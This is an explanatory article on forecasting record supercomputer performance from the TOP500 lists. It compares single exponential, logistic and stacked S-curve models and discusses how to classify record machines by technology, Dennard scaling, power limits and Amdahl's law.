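# Stacked S-curves in record supercomputer performance and the forecasting of compute

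## What supercomputer records measure and what a stacked S-curve is

A supercomputer is a machine that does arithmetic far faster than the ordinary computers of its day. Twice a year since June 1993, the TOP500 project has ranked the 500 fastest supercomputers that it knows of. The speed of the top-ranked machine has risen about 37-million-fold over that time. Forecasters usually treat this rise as one exponential, meaning growth by the same percentage every year. It can also be described as a stack of S-curves, in which each technology speeds up, matures and levels off, and overall speed keeps rising only because new technologies replace old ones. Both descriptions can fit the past closely, but they lead to different forecasts of computing power for science and artificial intelligence (AI).

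### The benchmark and the list

Supercomputer speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Floating-point numbers are the computer's version of scientific notation. For the TOP500, an operation is one addition or multiplication of two such numbers at 64-bit precision, which is about sixteen decimal digits. A gigaFLOP/s is 10^9 operations per second, a teraFLOP/s is 10^12, a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 and an exaFLOP/s is 10^18.

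The list gives two speeds for every machine. Rpeak, the theoretical peak, is calculated by multiplying the number of operations the hardware can complete per clock cycle by the number of cycles per second. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a 1.5 GHz Intel chip that completes four operations per cycle, for a peak of 6 gigaFLOP/s. No program runs faster than Rpeak, and real programs run slower because processors spend time waiting for data.

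Rmax is the speed that operators measure by running High Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that solves a dense system of n linear equations in n unknowns. The rules in TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* require a form of the elimination taught in school algebra, which fixes the work at about (2/3)n³ operations. Dividing that count by the running time gives the speed. The operators choose n, and Rmax is the highest speed they reach at any value of n.

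The first machine to top the list was the CM-5, built by Thinking Machines Corporation and housed at Los Alamos National Laboratory. TOP500's *CM-5/1024* lists its Rmax as 59.7 gigaFLOP/s, reached on a system of 52,224 equations. Solving that system takes about 9.5 × 10^13 operations, or a little over 26 minutes at that speed. The current record holder, a Chinese machine named LineShine, would need 43 millionths of a second at its rated speed, if so small a problem could use the whole machine.

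The rules also bar some shortcuts. Strassen's method multiplies matrices with fewer operations than the standard one, so a machine that used it would get credit for operations it had not performed. The rules also forbid solving the system at low precision and then refining the answer. These bans make a score from 1993 comparable with one from 2026.

The HPL score is not a general measure of usefulness, and the choice of measure can decide which machine holds the record. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives LineShine an Rmax of 2.198 exaFLOP/s and an Rpeak of 2.736. Scientific American's *China’s LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* reports that El Capitan, the American machine LineShine displaced, has a lower Rmax, 1.809, but a higher Rpeak, 2.821. El Capitan also leads on HPL-MxP, a related benchmark that permits lower precision, with 16.7 exaFLOP/s to LineShine's 7.92.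 AI training runs mostly at low precision, so this gap matters when using HPL records to judge AI hardware.

The list began as a one-off that Hans Meuer and Erich Strohmaier compiled for a seminar in Mannheim. They knew of several hundred supercomputers and doubted that there were a thousand, so they settled on 500, according to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*. They ranked machines by an actual benchmark result to exclude those that did not work. A machine whose owner never runs HPL, or keeps the result private, is not listed, however fast it is. The record series, which the competing models try to describe, consists of the machines that each set a new highest Rmax, with their dates.

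### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

A doubling time is the time in which a growing quantity doubles. Two dated measurements are enough to compute an average one:

doubling time = (years elapsed) / log2(later value / earlier value)

The number of doublings between two values is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. The record rose from the CM-5's 59.7 gigaFLOP/s in June 1993 to LineShine's 2.198 exaFLOP/s in June 2026. LineShine's figure is still the record, since TOP500 (2026) reported no change among the ten leading systems in November. The ratio is 3.68 × 10^7, which is 25.1 doublings in 33 years. That is one doubling every 1.3 years, or growth of about 70 percent a year. Using Rpeak instead of Rmax for both machines lengthens the doubling time by only about two weeks.

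Record supercomputer performance has grown more slowly since 2005, when IBM's Blue Gene/L held the record with 280.6 teraFLOP/s. The 12 doublings up to that point took about twelve years, or one year each. The 13 doublings since then took about twenty-one years, or 1.6 years each. A forecaster who extends the 33-year average is therefore assuming faster growth than that of the past two decades.

Growth on this scale does not fit on an ordinary chart. If LineShine were a bar one metre high, Japan's Fugaku, which took the record in 2020, would be 20 centimetres high and the CM-5 27 billionths of a metre. Analysts therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step upward multiplies the value by the same factor, such as ten. Growth by a constant percentage then covers the same height every year, so an exponential becomes a straight line. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper,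 and a slowdown bends it. However, large misses look small on a logarithmic axis. On a chart that spans eight powers of ten, a machine at twice the predicted speed sits barely above the line.

### The exponential and the logistic curve

An exponential has a starting value y0 and a growth rate k:

y(t) = y0 × exp(kt)

The doubling time is 0.693/k, so a doubling time of 1.3 years corresponds to a k of about 0.53 per year. The formula has no term that slows the growth.

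An S-curve, or sigmoid, starts in the same way and then levels off. The commonest is the logistic curve:

y(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

L is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never passes. The midpoint t0 is the date when the curve reaches half its ceiling and climbs fastest in absolute terms. The rate k sets how abrupt the transition is. With a k of 0.53, the curve takes a little over eight years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling.

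*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) starts from the equation for the S-curve, in which a quantity y grows at the relative rate k(1 − y/L), where L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate when y is far below it. At 1 percent of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 1 percent below k, so the curve is practically exponential. The growth rate falls to half of k at half the ceiling, and to a tenth of k at 90 percent of the ceiling. On a logarithmic chart, the curve loses its S shape and instead rises in a straight line before flattening out.

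*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extrapolating trends, names the logistic and the Gompertz curve as the two S-curves that technology forecasters use most. The Gompertz curve is lopsided because its growth begins to slow before it reaches half its ceiling.

### Stacking the curves

A stacked model adds several S-curves together. Each curve, here called a wave, represents a technology with its own ceiling, midpoint and rate. While the first wave is still rising, it supplies nearly all of the total. As it flattens, a second wave with a higher ceiling, until then too small to notice, overtakes it and keeps the total rising.

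Airspeed records are a familiar case. In May 1909 the record stood at 55 km/h, and by April 1939 a piston-engined Messerschmitt had raised it to 755 km/h. Propeller aircraft have gained little speed since, because shock waves form on the blades and airframe as they near the speed of sound. The piston record today is 855 km/h, a gain of 13 percent in nearly eight decades. Schaad's *First 50 Years of Aircraft Engines* describes a highly developed piston technology that met physical barriers just as demand for speed and altitude kept growing. Jets then took over the record. A Gloster Meteor flew at 976 km/h in November 1945, and an SR-71 Blackbird reached 3,529.56 km/h on 28 July 1976. The Blackbird's record still stands, and FAI's *40 Years Ago Today* (2016) celebrated its fortieth anniversary.

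Someone who had drawn a single exponential through the 1909 and 1976 records would have expected about 78,000 km/h by now, nearly three times the speed of a spacecraft in low orbit. The stack failed to continue because no third wave came. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives two reasons, a physical limit on the last type of engine and a lack of will to develop a better one. The second seems to me the weightier

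 of the two, since the X-15, a rocket plane that a bomber carried aloft, had already flown at 7,274 km/h in 1967. Faster flight was possible; nobody wanted a faster jet enough to pay for one. A ceiling in a record series can be a matter of budgets as much as of physics, and that applies to supercomputers too.

*Big and Small* (2010) reports that in particle accelerators, from 1930 onward, each technology grew exponentially up to a ceiling and then a new one took over. The envelope, the smooth curve along the tops of these successive waves of growth, was also exponential. Energy rose by a factor of 10^10 in 60 years, doubling every 1.8 years.

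Some researchers consider the waves a distraction. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) argues that S-curves describe short stretches of a noisy exponential and fail over the long term. One of its examples is optical lithography, the printing of circuits onto chips with light, where an apparent flattening did not last. But the argument concerns the best performance across a whole field, regardless of the technology, and a stacked model can produce the same long-run trend. Whether a forecaster can assume that another wave will come remains in dispute. That assumption held for 60 years in accelerators but failed for airspeed.

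*What Next?*, a 1999 essay on research goals for information technology, found three growth curves in computing performance per unit of price. The doubling time was seven years before transistors, 2.3 years with discrete electronics, and one year from 1985, when designers put whole processors on a chip. This pattern is a segmented exponential, a model in which the growth rate changes at a few break dates and is constant between them. The model allows for changes of technology without assuming that any technology has a performance limit.

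### Two forecasts from one past

A small calculation shows how much depends on the choice of curve. It compares an exponential with a single logistic curve that has the same k. The exponential passes through the CM-5 and LineShine. The logistic curve also passes through LineShine, and its ceiling is ten times LineShine's speed. Neither curve is a serious fit to the records.

| June of | Exponential | Logistic | Exponential ÷ logistic |
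|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 59.7 gigaFLOP/s | 66.3 gigaFLOP/s | 0.9 |
| 2026 | 2.198 exaFLOP/s | 2.198 exaFLOP/s | 1 |
| 2031 | 31 exaFLOP/s | 13 exaFLOP/s | 2.3 |
| 2036 | 431 exaFLOP/s | 21 exaFLOP/s | 21 |

The two curves never differ by more than about 11 percent during the 33 years. The records scatter much more widely than that. Blue Gene/L, for example, ran at more than six times the speed that this exponential gives for 2005. No statistical test on such data could tell the two curves apart, but ten years after the period ends they differ by a factor of twenty.

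The difference comes entirely from the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues' central point is that early data, from well below the ceiling, show the growth rate clearly but the ceiling hardly at all. Fitting software does not supply the missing information. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, warns that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the constraints of the procedure allow. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert used a curve of this family to predict that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues count his forecast among many predicted peak dates that passed while production kept rising.

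A stacked model has this weakness in whichever wave is still climbing, and it also needs an assumption about technologies that have not yet set a record. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) applies sigmoids to the abilities of AI models and also depends on future technologies. If its model is right, exponential growth will continue only with new breakthroughs. In the example above, the logistic curve passes its midpoint in 2030. A second wave of the right size, arriving at about that time, would keep the 2036 record near the exponential's 431 exaFLOP/s, compared with 21 exaFLOP/s without one.

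## Collecting the records and dividing them by technology

To fit a stack of S-curves, a forecaster needs the date and speed of every record and must decide which technology each record belongs to. The dates and speeds are public, but assigning the technologies takes judgement and largely determines how many curves the model will contain.

### The record table

Twenty-two machines have set a new Rmax record since June 1993. The table below sorts them into four groups. Vector machines have processors that apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. Massively parallel machines link hundreds or thousands of simpler processors. Clusters and multicore machines join many ordinary computers, or chips that each hold several processors (cores). Accelerated machines add chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic while a conventional processor (CPU) runs the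 program.

The dates, speeds and processors come mainly from TOP500's history of its number-one systems. If a machine was upgraded and beat its own record, the table also gives its last record. TOP500 did not list power until 2008. For Frontier and El Capitan, the table's power figures are Rmax divided by the speed per watt that TOP500 lists.

| First record | Machine | Rmax, FLOP/s | Last record after upgrades | Power, MW | Processors | Group |
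|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 1993 | CM-5 | 59.7 giga | – | – | 1,024 processors | Parallel |
| Nov 1993 | Numerical Wind Tunnel | 124.2 giga | 170 giga | – | 140 vector processors, later 167 | Vector |
| Jun 1994 | Paragon XP/S 140 | 143.4 giga | – | – | 3,680 Intel processors | Parallel |
| Jun 1996 | SR2201 | 232.4 giga | – | – | 1,024 Hitachi processors | Parallel |
| Nov 1996 | CP-PACS | 368.2 giga | – | – | 2,048 Hitachi processors | Parallel |
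| Jun 1997 | ASCI Red | 1.07 tera | 2.38 tera | – | 7,264 Intel processors at first | Parallel |
| Nov 2000 | ASCI White | 4.9 tera | 7.2 tera | – | 8,192 IBM Power3 | Cluster |
| Jun 2002 | Earth Simulator | 35.86 tera | – | – | NEC vector processors | Vector |
| Nov 2004 | Blue Gene/L | 70.72 tera | 478.2 tera | – | Low-power IBM processors | Parallel |
| Jun 2008 | Roadrunner | 1.03 peta | 1.11 peta | 2.3 | IBM Cell and AMD Opteron | Accelerated |
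| Nov 2009 | Jaguar | 1.76 peta | – | 7.0 | AMD Opteron | Multicore |
| Nov 2010 | Tianhe-1A | 2.57 peta | – | 4.0 | Intel Xeon and Nvidia GPUs | Accelerated |
| Jun 2011 | K computer | 8.16 peta | 10.51 peta | 12.7 (upgraded) | 8-core Fujitsu SPARC64 | Multicore |
| Jun 2012 | Sequoia | 16.32 peta | – | 7.9 | 16-core IBM Power | Multicore |
| Nov 2012 | Titan | 17.59 peta | – | 8.2 | AMD Opteron and Nvidia GPUs | Accelerated |
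| Jun 2013 | Tianhe-2 | 33.86 peta | – | 17.8 | Intel Xeon and Xeon Phi | Accelerated |
| Jun 2016 | Sunway TaihuLight | 93.01 peta | – | 15.3 | 260-core Sunway | Multicore |
| Jun 2018 | Summit | 122.3 peta | 148.6 peta | 8.8 | IBM Power9 and Nvidia GPUs | Accelerated |
| Jun 2020 | Fugaku | 415.5 peta | 442.0 peta | 28.3 | 48-core Fujitsu A64FX | Multicore |
| Jun 2022 | Frontier | 1.102 exa | 1.206 exa | 21.1 | AMD CPUs and GPUs | Accelerated |
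| Nov 2024 | El Capitan | 1.742 exa | 1.809 exa | 29.6 | AMD chips combining CPU and GPU | Accelerated |
| Jun 2026 | LineShine | 2.198 exa | – | 42.2 | 304-core LX2 | Disputed |

Power is the least reliable column. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives 29 MW for Frontier and 36 MW for El Capitan, 37 and 22 percent more than TOP500's efficiency figures imply. Many operators lower on the list don't report power at all. *Recent Technology Trends in High-Performance Computing* (Konyukhov and Moskovsky, 2025) found it missing for 250 to 300 of the 500 systems on an average list.

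The series could start before 1993. Control Data's CDC 6600 of 1964 ran at about 3 megaFLOP/s (a megaFLOP/s is 10^6 operations per second), and the Cray-1 of 1976 ran at 160. Speed doubled every 2.0 years from the CDC 6600 to the CM-5 and has doubled every 1.3 years since, so a forecaster who starts in 1993 sees only a period of unusually fast growth. Including the early machines would also cover the rise of vector computing, most of which came before the TOP500 existed.

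The early figures are nominal speeds, closer to Rpeak than to Rmax. The CM-5 had an Rpeak of 131 gigaFLOP/s, more than twice its Rmax, so combining the two kinds of figure can misplace the curve by a full doubling. Also, nobody ranked machines by a common test in 1964. The early figures can serve as a rough check on the long-run slope, but they do not belong in the same fit as the Rmax figures.

### What to count

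Rmax favours machines without separate accelerators, which tend to reach a higher share of their theoretical peak. The K computer reached 93 percent, according to TOP500's *November 2011* (2011). Sequoia, Fugaku and LineShine reached about 80 percent, and TaihuLight reached 74 percent. Among the accelerated machines, Tianhe-1A reached 55 percent, and Tianhe-2, Titan, Frontier and El Capitan reached between 62 and 66 percent. Konyukhov and Moskovsky likewise found that the ratio of Rmax to Rpeak fell across the list as the share of accelerator cores grew.

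The choice between Rmax and Rpeak can shift a fitted wave. From the K computer to Titan, a year later, Rmax rose 1.7-fold and Rpeak 2.4-fold, so the jump from accelerators seems larger in a series of Rpeak records. LineShine would not appear in that series, because El Capitan has a higher Rpeak. Rmax is the better basis for a fit because operators have to demonstrate it, but it probably understates the accelerator wave by about a fifth relative to CPU-only machines.

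Upgrades pose another problem. The 22 machines account for 38 record scores, because operators enlarge their machines or tune the software. Blue Gene/L alone set four, and its speed rose nearly sevenfold between 2004 and 2007. Counting every score gives that design four data points in the fit, while counting only the first leaves out almost three doublings in speed. Scores can also keep rising after a machine has lost the record, as Frontier's did, to 1.353 exaFLOP/s.

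Our World in Data (2026) uses a simpler rule, taking the fastest machine of each year from 1993 to 2025. This gives evenly spaced points but includes Tianhe-2 three times at the same speed. A fitting program treats these repeated values as a plateau, although the machine just had no successor for three years. The record series has no repeats, but its points are fewer and unevenly spaced.

The same lists also give the combined speed of all 500 machines and the speed of the machine in place 500. Both series are smoother than the record, though a single machine can still raise the combined speed sharply. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) reports that the combined speed rose from 14.99 to 18.74 exaFLOP/s in the six months to June 2026. LineShine's score equals 59 percent of that increase.

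Since 2019, performance at place 500 has grown much more slowly than the record. A machine needed about 0.42 gigaFLOP/s to enter the first list, 1.02 petaFLOP/s in June 2019 and 2.66 petaFLOP/s in June 2026. This threshold doubled every 1.2 years up to 2019 and every 5.1 years from then to 2026, while the record doubled every 1.8 years over the later period. Using place 500 to measure supercomputing would therefore greatly understate recent growth in the fastest machines.

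The last choice is which arithmetic precision to track. Fugaku passed one exaFLOP/s on a mixed-precision benchmark in June 2020, two years before Frontier did so in 64-bit arithmetic. El Capitan kept the mixed-precision lead when LineShine took the 64-bit record. Only the 64-bit series goes back to 1993, so it is the natural one to use for studying successive technologies.

### Machines that never entered

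The US National Security Agency submitted systems to the TOP500 until 1998. The operators of Blue Waters, a large American machine of the 2010s, declined to submit it because they did not think the benchmark measured useful work.

The missing Chinese machines matter more. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, lists two Chinese exascale machines without official scores. OceanLight has a peak of about 1.5 exaFLOP/s, and Tianhe-3A has a peak of 2.05. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026), a simulation study that ran on both families of machine, gives 1.5 exaFLOP/s for the Sunway system and 1.6 for Tianhe-3.

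OceanLight was complete in March 2021. If it reached the same share of its peak performance as TaihuLight, its predecessor from the same designers, it would have scored about 1.1 exaFLOP/s. That would have been two and a half times the official record at the time and about the same as Frontier's score fifteen months later. Adding this one estimated point would move the arrival of exascale computing about a year earlier and remove the large jump at Frontier.

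Some AI companies' machines are also missing from the records. Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud system with 14,400 Nvidia H100 GPUs, scored 561 petaFLOP/s, or 39 teraFLOP/s per GPU. In late 2024 xAI, an AI company, reportedly had 100,000 of the same GPUs at its site in Memphis. At Eagle's rate they would reach 3.9 exaFLOP/s, more than twice El Capitan's record of that November. This estimate is generous because larger machines tend to lose some efficiency and the site was reportedly short of power at the time. Even reduced by a third, it exceeds LineShine's score two years later.

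The list also includes machines that arguably do not belong on it. Morgan leaves out the many systems at cloud providers and telecom companies, mainly in China, because they do no scientific supercomputing. These systems barely affect the record series, but they occupy many of the lower ranks and so distort the figure for 500th place.

### What limited each technology

Vector processors suit scientific work, which often applies the same operation to long rows of numbers. But they were expensive because they were special designs made in small numbers, while the processors in parallel machines benefited from the much larger market for ordinary computers. According to TOP500, funding also changed in the mid-1990s, when the US Department of Energy's ASCI programme, which served defence, became a new source of money and paid for ASCI Red.

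The speed of vector machines had not levelled off when buyers switched to other designs. It doubled about every year between November 1994, when the Numerical Wind Tunnel ran at 170 gigaFLOP/s, and June 2002, when the Earth Simulator ran at 35.86 teraFLOP/s. The Earth Simulator was almost five times as fast as the previous record holder and kept first place for five TOP500 lists. A logistic curve fitted to vector machines would need a ceiling that can't be seen in the data, because the series ends during its steepest rise.

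Keeping thousands of processors busy was difficult on massively parallel machines. On the Paragon, Intel's operating system scaled poorly, so engineers at Sandia National Laboratories replaced it with their own lightweight one. Once such problems were under control, performance grew as builders added processors and chipmakers made each one faster. Growth from faster processors stalled in the mid-2000s.

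It had rested on a relation that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the number of switches per second. Suppose a chipmaker shrinks every dimension by a factor κ and lowers the voltage by the same factor. C falls by κ and V² by κ², while f can rise by κ. Power per transistor falls by κ², and so does the area that the transistor occupies. The new chip has more transistors, runs faster and gives off no more heat per square millimetre.

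Dennard scaling ended around 2005. At very low voltages transistors leak current even when they are off, so designers could not keep reducing V. With V fixed, raising f by a factor of κ leaves the power per transistor unchanged, and heat per square millimetre grows by κ², doubling with every 30 percent reduction in transistor size.

Chipmakers responded by holding clock speeds down and putting more cores on each chip. Individual cores also got faster between two of the record machines, the K computer and LineShine, but only by doing more in each cycle. A K computer core completed 8 operations per cycle at 2.0 GHz in 2011, while a LineShine core completes 128 at 1.55 GHz.

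Electricity supply then limited multicore machines. Jaguar beat Roadrunner in 2009 with ordinary multicore chips, but it drew three times the power to run 1.7 times as fast. An ordinary core uses much of its energy to fetch and schedule instructions. Accelerators spread that overhead across many arithmetic units, so they do more work per watt on regular problems such as Linpack.

Data movement is usually blamed for holding accelerators back, because the GPU must wait for data from the CPU. SYSU, the university of LineShine's designers, says that putting matrix units inside the CPU removes this bottleneck. El Capitan gives reason to doubt this, because its chips combine CPU and GPU in one package, yet it reaches only 64 percent of its peak performance. Power is a clearer limit, since El Capitan draws nearly 30 MW.

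### Records that fit two groups

Since Roadrunner took the record in 2008, it has passed between accelerated machines and CPU-only machines nine times, if LineShine counts as a CPU machine. In a textbook stack of S-curves, one technology overtakes another and keeps the lead. Either two S-curves have been rising in parallel for eighteen years, or the boundary between the two technologies is in the wrong place.

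Roadrunner combined AMD's Opteron processors with an improved version of the Cell chip from Sony's PlayStation 3. The Cell chips supplied more than nine-tenths of its peak speed, which is a good reason to call them accelerators, but no later record machine used Cell. A modeller can treat Roadrunner as the first point of the accelerator wave or as the only point of a separate technology. A curve with three parameters cannot be fitted to one point, so in practice Roadrunner has to be grouped with the GPU machines.

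Energy efficiency suggests that a machine doesn't need separate accelerators to belong to the newer group. TOP500 (2012) lists Sequoia at 16.32 petaFLOP/s on 7.9 MW and Titan at 17.59 petaFLOP/s on 8.2 MW. Both achieve about 2.1 gigaFLOP/s per watt, though only Titan has GPUs. Fugaku, which also has no GPUs, came within a few percent of Summit's efficiency two years after Summit appeared. The K computer, at 0.8 gigaFLOP/s per watt, does belong to the older multicore group.

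TaihuLight's processor is hard to classify for another reason. Its 4 management cores and 256 simpler arithmetic cores divide the work much as a CPU and a GPU do, but on one chip. Tianhe-3 goes further, with 16 general-purpose cores, 96 control cores and 1,536 accelerator cores in each processor. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* nevertheless classes it as CPU-based, a label that describes how the parts are packaged much more than how the machine gets its speed.

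### LineShine's processor

LineShine contains 45,360 LX2 processors and no GPUs. Each LX2 has 304 cores that use the Armv9 instruction set. Dongarra gives the processor a peak of 60.3 teraFLOP/s at 690 watts, with high-bandwidth memory in the same package. James (2026), in *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*, finds this memory arrangement closer to that of Fugaku's A64FX than to that of an ordinary server chip. The LX2's manufacturer and fabrication process are not public.

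Each core has a vector unit and a matrix unit. Morgan credits the vector units with the machine's 64-bit speed, but the figures point to the matrix units. *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (2026), a study of wave simulations on the chip, explains how they work. The unit takes two rows of numbers, multiplies every number in one row by every number in the other, and adds the products to a running table. A row holds eight 64-bit numbers, so one step involves 64 multiplications and 64 additions. At one step per cycle, the peak of a processor is

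304 cores × 1.55 × 10^9 cycles per second × 128 operations = 60.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s

This is exactly Dongarra's figure, and multiplying it by 45,360 processors gives LineShine's listed Rpeak. According to the same study, the matrix units' peak is about four times that of the vector units. With the vector units alone, LineShine's peak would be about 0.7 exaFLOP/s, well under half of El Capitan's measured speed.

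LineShine has the layout of Fugaku but gets its speed from dense matrix hardware like that in modern GPUs. Its efficiency is also similar to that of accelerated machines: TOP500 lists 52.07 gigaFLOP/s per watt for LineShine, compared with 52.23 for Frontier in 2022 and 58.89 for El Capitan in 2024. LineShine belongs with these machines if the waves represent technologies with different physical ceilings, but with Fugaku if they represent ways of organising a computer. Fitting the stack both ways would show how much this choice changes the forecast.

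LineShine shows little sign of starting a new wave. It beat El Capitan by drawing more power. El Capitan scaled up to 42.2 MW at the same efficiency would run at about 2.5 exaFLOP/s. Morgan similarly notes that the practical limits on China's all-CPU machines are space and power, and that their sponsors can afford both.

### When growth slowed, and why

Strohmaier and the list's other authors date the slowdown in the performance of the 500th-ranked machine to about 2008, when growth fell from roughly 90 percent a year to 55 percent. They date the slowdown in the combined performance of all 500 machines to about 2013. Forecasters were slow to allow for the slowdown. Konyukhov and Moskovsky recall that extrapolations made in 2007 and 2008 put the first exascale machine in 2018, four years before Frontier.

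The end of Dennard scaling fits the first date well. Machines near the bottom of the list generally use mature chips, so a change in chipmaking around 2005 would take a few years to reach them. It does not explain why growth in the sum did not slow until 2013, but rising power use probably does. The record machine's power rose from 2.3 MW for Roadrunner in 2008 to 17.8 MW for Tianhe-2 in 2013 (TOP500, 2013). Operators of the largest machines, which account for much of the sum, were using more power to make up for slower progress in chips.

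Dividing the growth of the record into power and efficiency helps to separate the causes. The factors below use each machine's first record score.

| From → to | Years | Speed | Power | Speed per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner → Titan | 4.4 | × 17 | × 3.5 | × 4.9 |
| Titan → Summit | 5.6 | × 7.0 | × 1.1 | × 6.5 |
| Summit → Frontier | 4.0 | × 9.0 | × 2.4 | × 3.8 |
| Frontier → LineShine | 4.0 | × 2.0 | × 2.0 | × 1.0 |

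Efficiency doubled about every two years in each of the first three periods, so the slow growth from Titan to Summit cannot have come from a sudden failure of chip technology. Instead, the power consumption of the record machine stopped rising. This supports Morgan, who blames the slowdown much more on budgets than on technology, though we cannot tell from power figures whether money, cooling or the local grid limited consumption. Konyukhov and Moskovsky blame both slower progress in microelectronics and tight budgets.

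The last row looks different because power has doubled along with the record since 2022. China's limited access to advanced chipmaking may partly explain this, but El Capitan, with the best AMD chips of 2024, was only 13 percent more efficient than Frontier. Four years and two machines are limited evidence. But if efficiency keeps stalling, budgets and technology will no longer be separate explanations, because each doubling of speed will need twice the electricity.

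Longer machine lifetimes mostly affect the lower part of the list. In the early 2000s, about 160 of the 500 systems on each list were new, enough to replace the whole list in about a year and a half. By the end of the 2010s, the number had fallen to between 40 and 50, according to Konyukhov and Moskovsky. TaihuLight, which set its record in 2016, still holds 27th place. Keeping old machines directly slows performance growth at place 500, but owners keep them partly because chips are improving more slowly and a new machine would be only slightly better.

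### The list of November 2026

The newest list, published on 16 November 2026, left LineShine in first place. Only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the lowest turnover in the list's history, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). At that pace, replacing all 500 machines would take more than nine years.

*China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the low number to AI data centres, which are buying up new hardware while traditional supercomputers get lower priority. This explanation is plausible for the past few years, as AI companies and laboratories compete for the same GPUs and memory. But it cannot explain the whole decline, because turnover had already dropped by about two-thirds before 2020, when AI companies were buying far less. AI demand can explain at most the fall from 40 or 50 new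 systems to 27.

China's withdrawal also affects the count. China had 228 systems on the list in November 2019, 31 in June 2026 and 18 that November, so at least 13 of the 27 machines that dropped out of the newest list were Chinese. Some of their successors may be running but unlisted.

These explanations have different consequences for a fitted curve. If chips are improving more slowly, a flattening record is evidence of a ceiling. If the chips are going to AI companies that do not run Linpack, the record can flatten while the world's computing power keeps growing just as fast. A logistic curve fitted to the TOP500 would then put the ceiling too low.

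## Writing the model as a sum of S-curves

Fitting one logistic curve to the records assumes a single ceiling, with no successor technology to raise it. By the 1960s, forecasters were instead drawing an envelope over a series of S-curves.

### Envelope curves

The physicist M. Stanley Livingston published a chart of this kind for particle accelerators in 1954. Robert Ayres presented the envelope curve as a general forecasting method in a 1968 book chapter and a 1969 textbook. In *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 report for NATO, Hetman describes how the forecaster plots the life cycle of every technology that performs the same function, then draws the curve that touches them all. The method assumes that progress has a kind of inertia and that each new technology takes over before the old one reaches its limits.

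The method is attractive because the forecaster does not have to know what the next technology will be. But Hetman expected the envelope itself to flatten into a logistic curve in the long run, and he noticed that the literature had been repeating the same examples for a decade. One of his own charts shows the method's risk. It plots speed from trains and cars through aircraft and chemical rockets to nuclear rockets and interstellar spacecraft on a time axis that ends in 2000, but no nuclear rocket had flown by then.

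Ayres later lost some of his confidence. In *Turning point*, Ayres (2006) recalls that he had once made the strongest argument for continued economic growth, the inertia of past trends. He then lists drivers of growth that were running out, including gains in how efficiently the United States turned fuel into useful work, which had been greatest before 1970.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil applied the idea to computing. He charted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy over the twentieth century, across five generations of hardware: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Performance rose by a factor of about 10^14 over the century. Kurzweil expected the trend to last another hundred years, with a jump to a new technology every couple of decades.

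### Denning and Lewis's argument

In 2017 the computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis tried to explain why whole computer systems, not just chips, had improved so steadily. They argued that growth must be exponential at three levels at once, because any level that lagged would hold back the others.

The first level is the chip. Chips consist of huge numbers of identical parts, so shrinking each part's length and width by 30 percent doubles the number that fits. Few other products can be improved this way. A car that did 1,600 miles per gallon would be about six doublings better than the most efficient models, and no known technology would make that possible.

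At the level of the whole machine, faster chips help only if memory, networks and cooling keep up and if the processors can share the work. Amdahl's law gives the limit on sharing. If a share p of the work has to run on one processor, then n processors give

speedup = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/n)

With p at 10 percent, even a million processors cannot deliver more than a tenfold speedup. If p stays the same and builders add processors exponentially, so that n = exp(kt), the formula becomes a logistic curve with rate k and ceiling 1/p. A technology that grows only in this way therefore follows an S-curve exactly.

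Denning and Lewis think most large workloads avoid this limit. They cite John Gustafson, who observed that people with more processors take on bigger problems. If only the parallel part grows, n processors do p + (1 − p)n times the work of one in the same time. With p still at 10 percent, 1,000 processors do about 900 times the work. Large machines benefit in the same way on HPL, because their operators choose the problem size.

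Végh (2017) was less optimistic. *How Amdahl's law restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* argues that the law limits the size of supercomputers and that reaching an exaFLOP/s would require serious improvements. Végh estimates p from the number of processors and the ratio of Rmax to Rpeak. His method gives about 1 in 860 for the CM-5 and, counting each core as a processor, 1 in 56 million for LineShine. Had p stayed at the CM-5's value, no machine could have run HPL more than 860 times as fast as one of its own processors. Designers raised that limit about 66,000-fold in 33 years. The limit is real, but it rises as p falls, and Végh had already found p falling roughly exponentially over the first 25 years of his data.

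The third level is the community of users. The cost of a new chip factory doubles about every four years, so chipmakers need a growing market to pay for each generation. Sales of any one technology follow a logistic curve because each user recruits others until few non-users are left. When sales approach saturation, companies move to a newer technology whose sales are still growing exponentially. Denning and Lewis call this technology jumping. They therefore accept an S-curve for each technology but still predict decades of exponential growth for computing as a whole.

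The argument switches between two kinds of S-curve. Denning and Lewis derive a logistic curve for the number of users, but the supercomputer records measure speed. The difference matters because a saturated market ends the funding for the next generation of chips, while speed is limited by heat, leakage or serial work, which more money may or may not overcome.

Some of their figures also overstate past growth. They say the fastest computers improved by a factor of 10^12 from 1965 to 2015, doubling every 1.3 years. The record holders in those years, the CDC 6600 and Tianhe-2, differ by a factor of only about 10^10, which means doubling every 1.5 years. They also give a doubling time of 1.3 years for Kurzweil's chart, but growth by a factor of 10^14 in a century means a doubling time of a little over two years.

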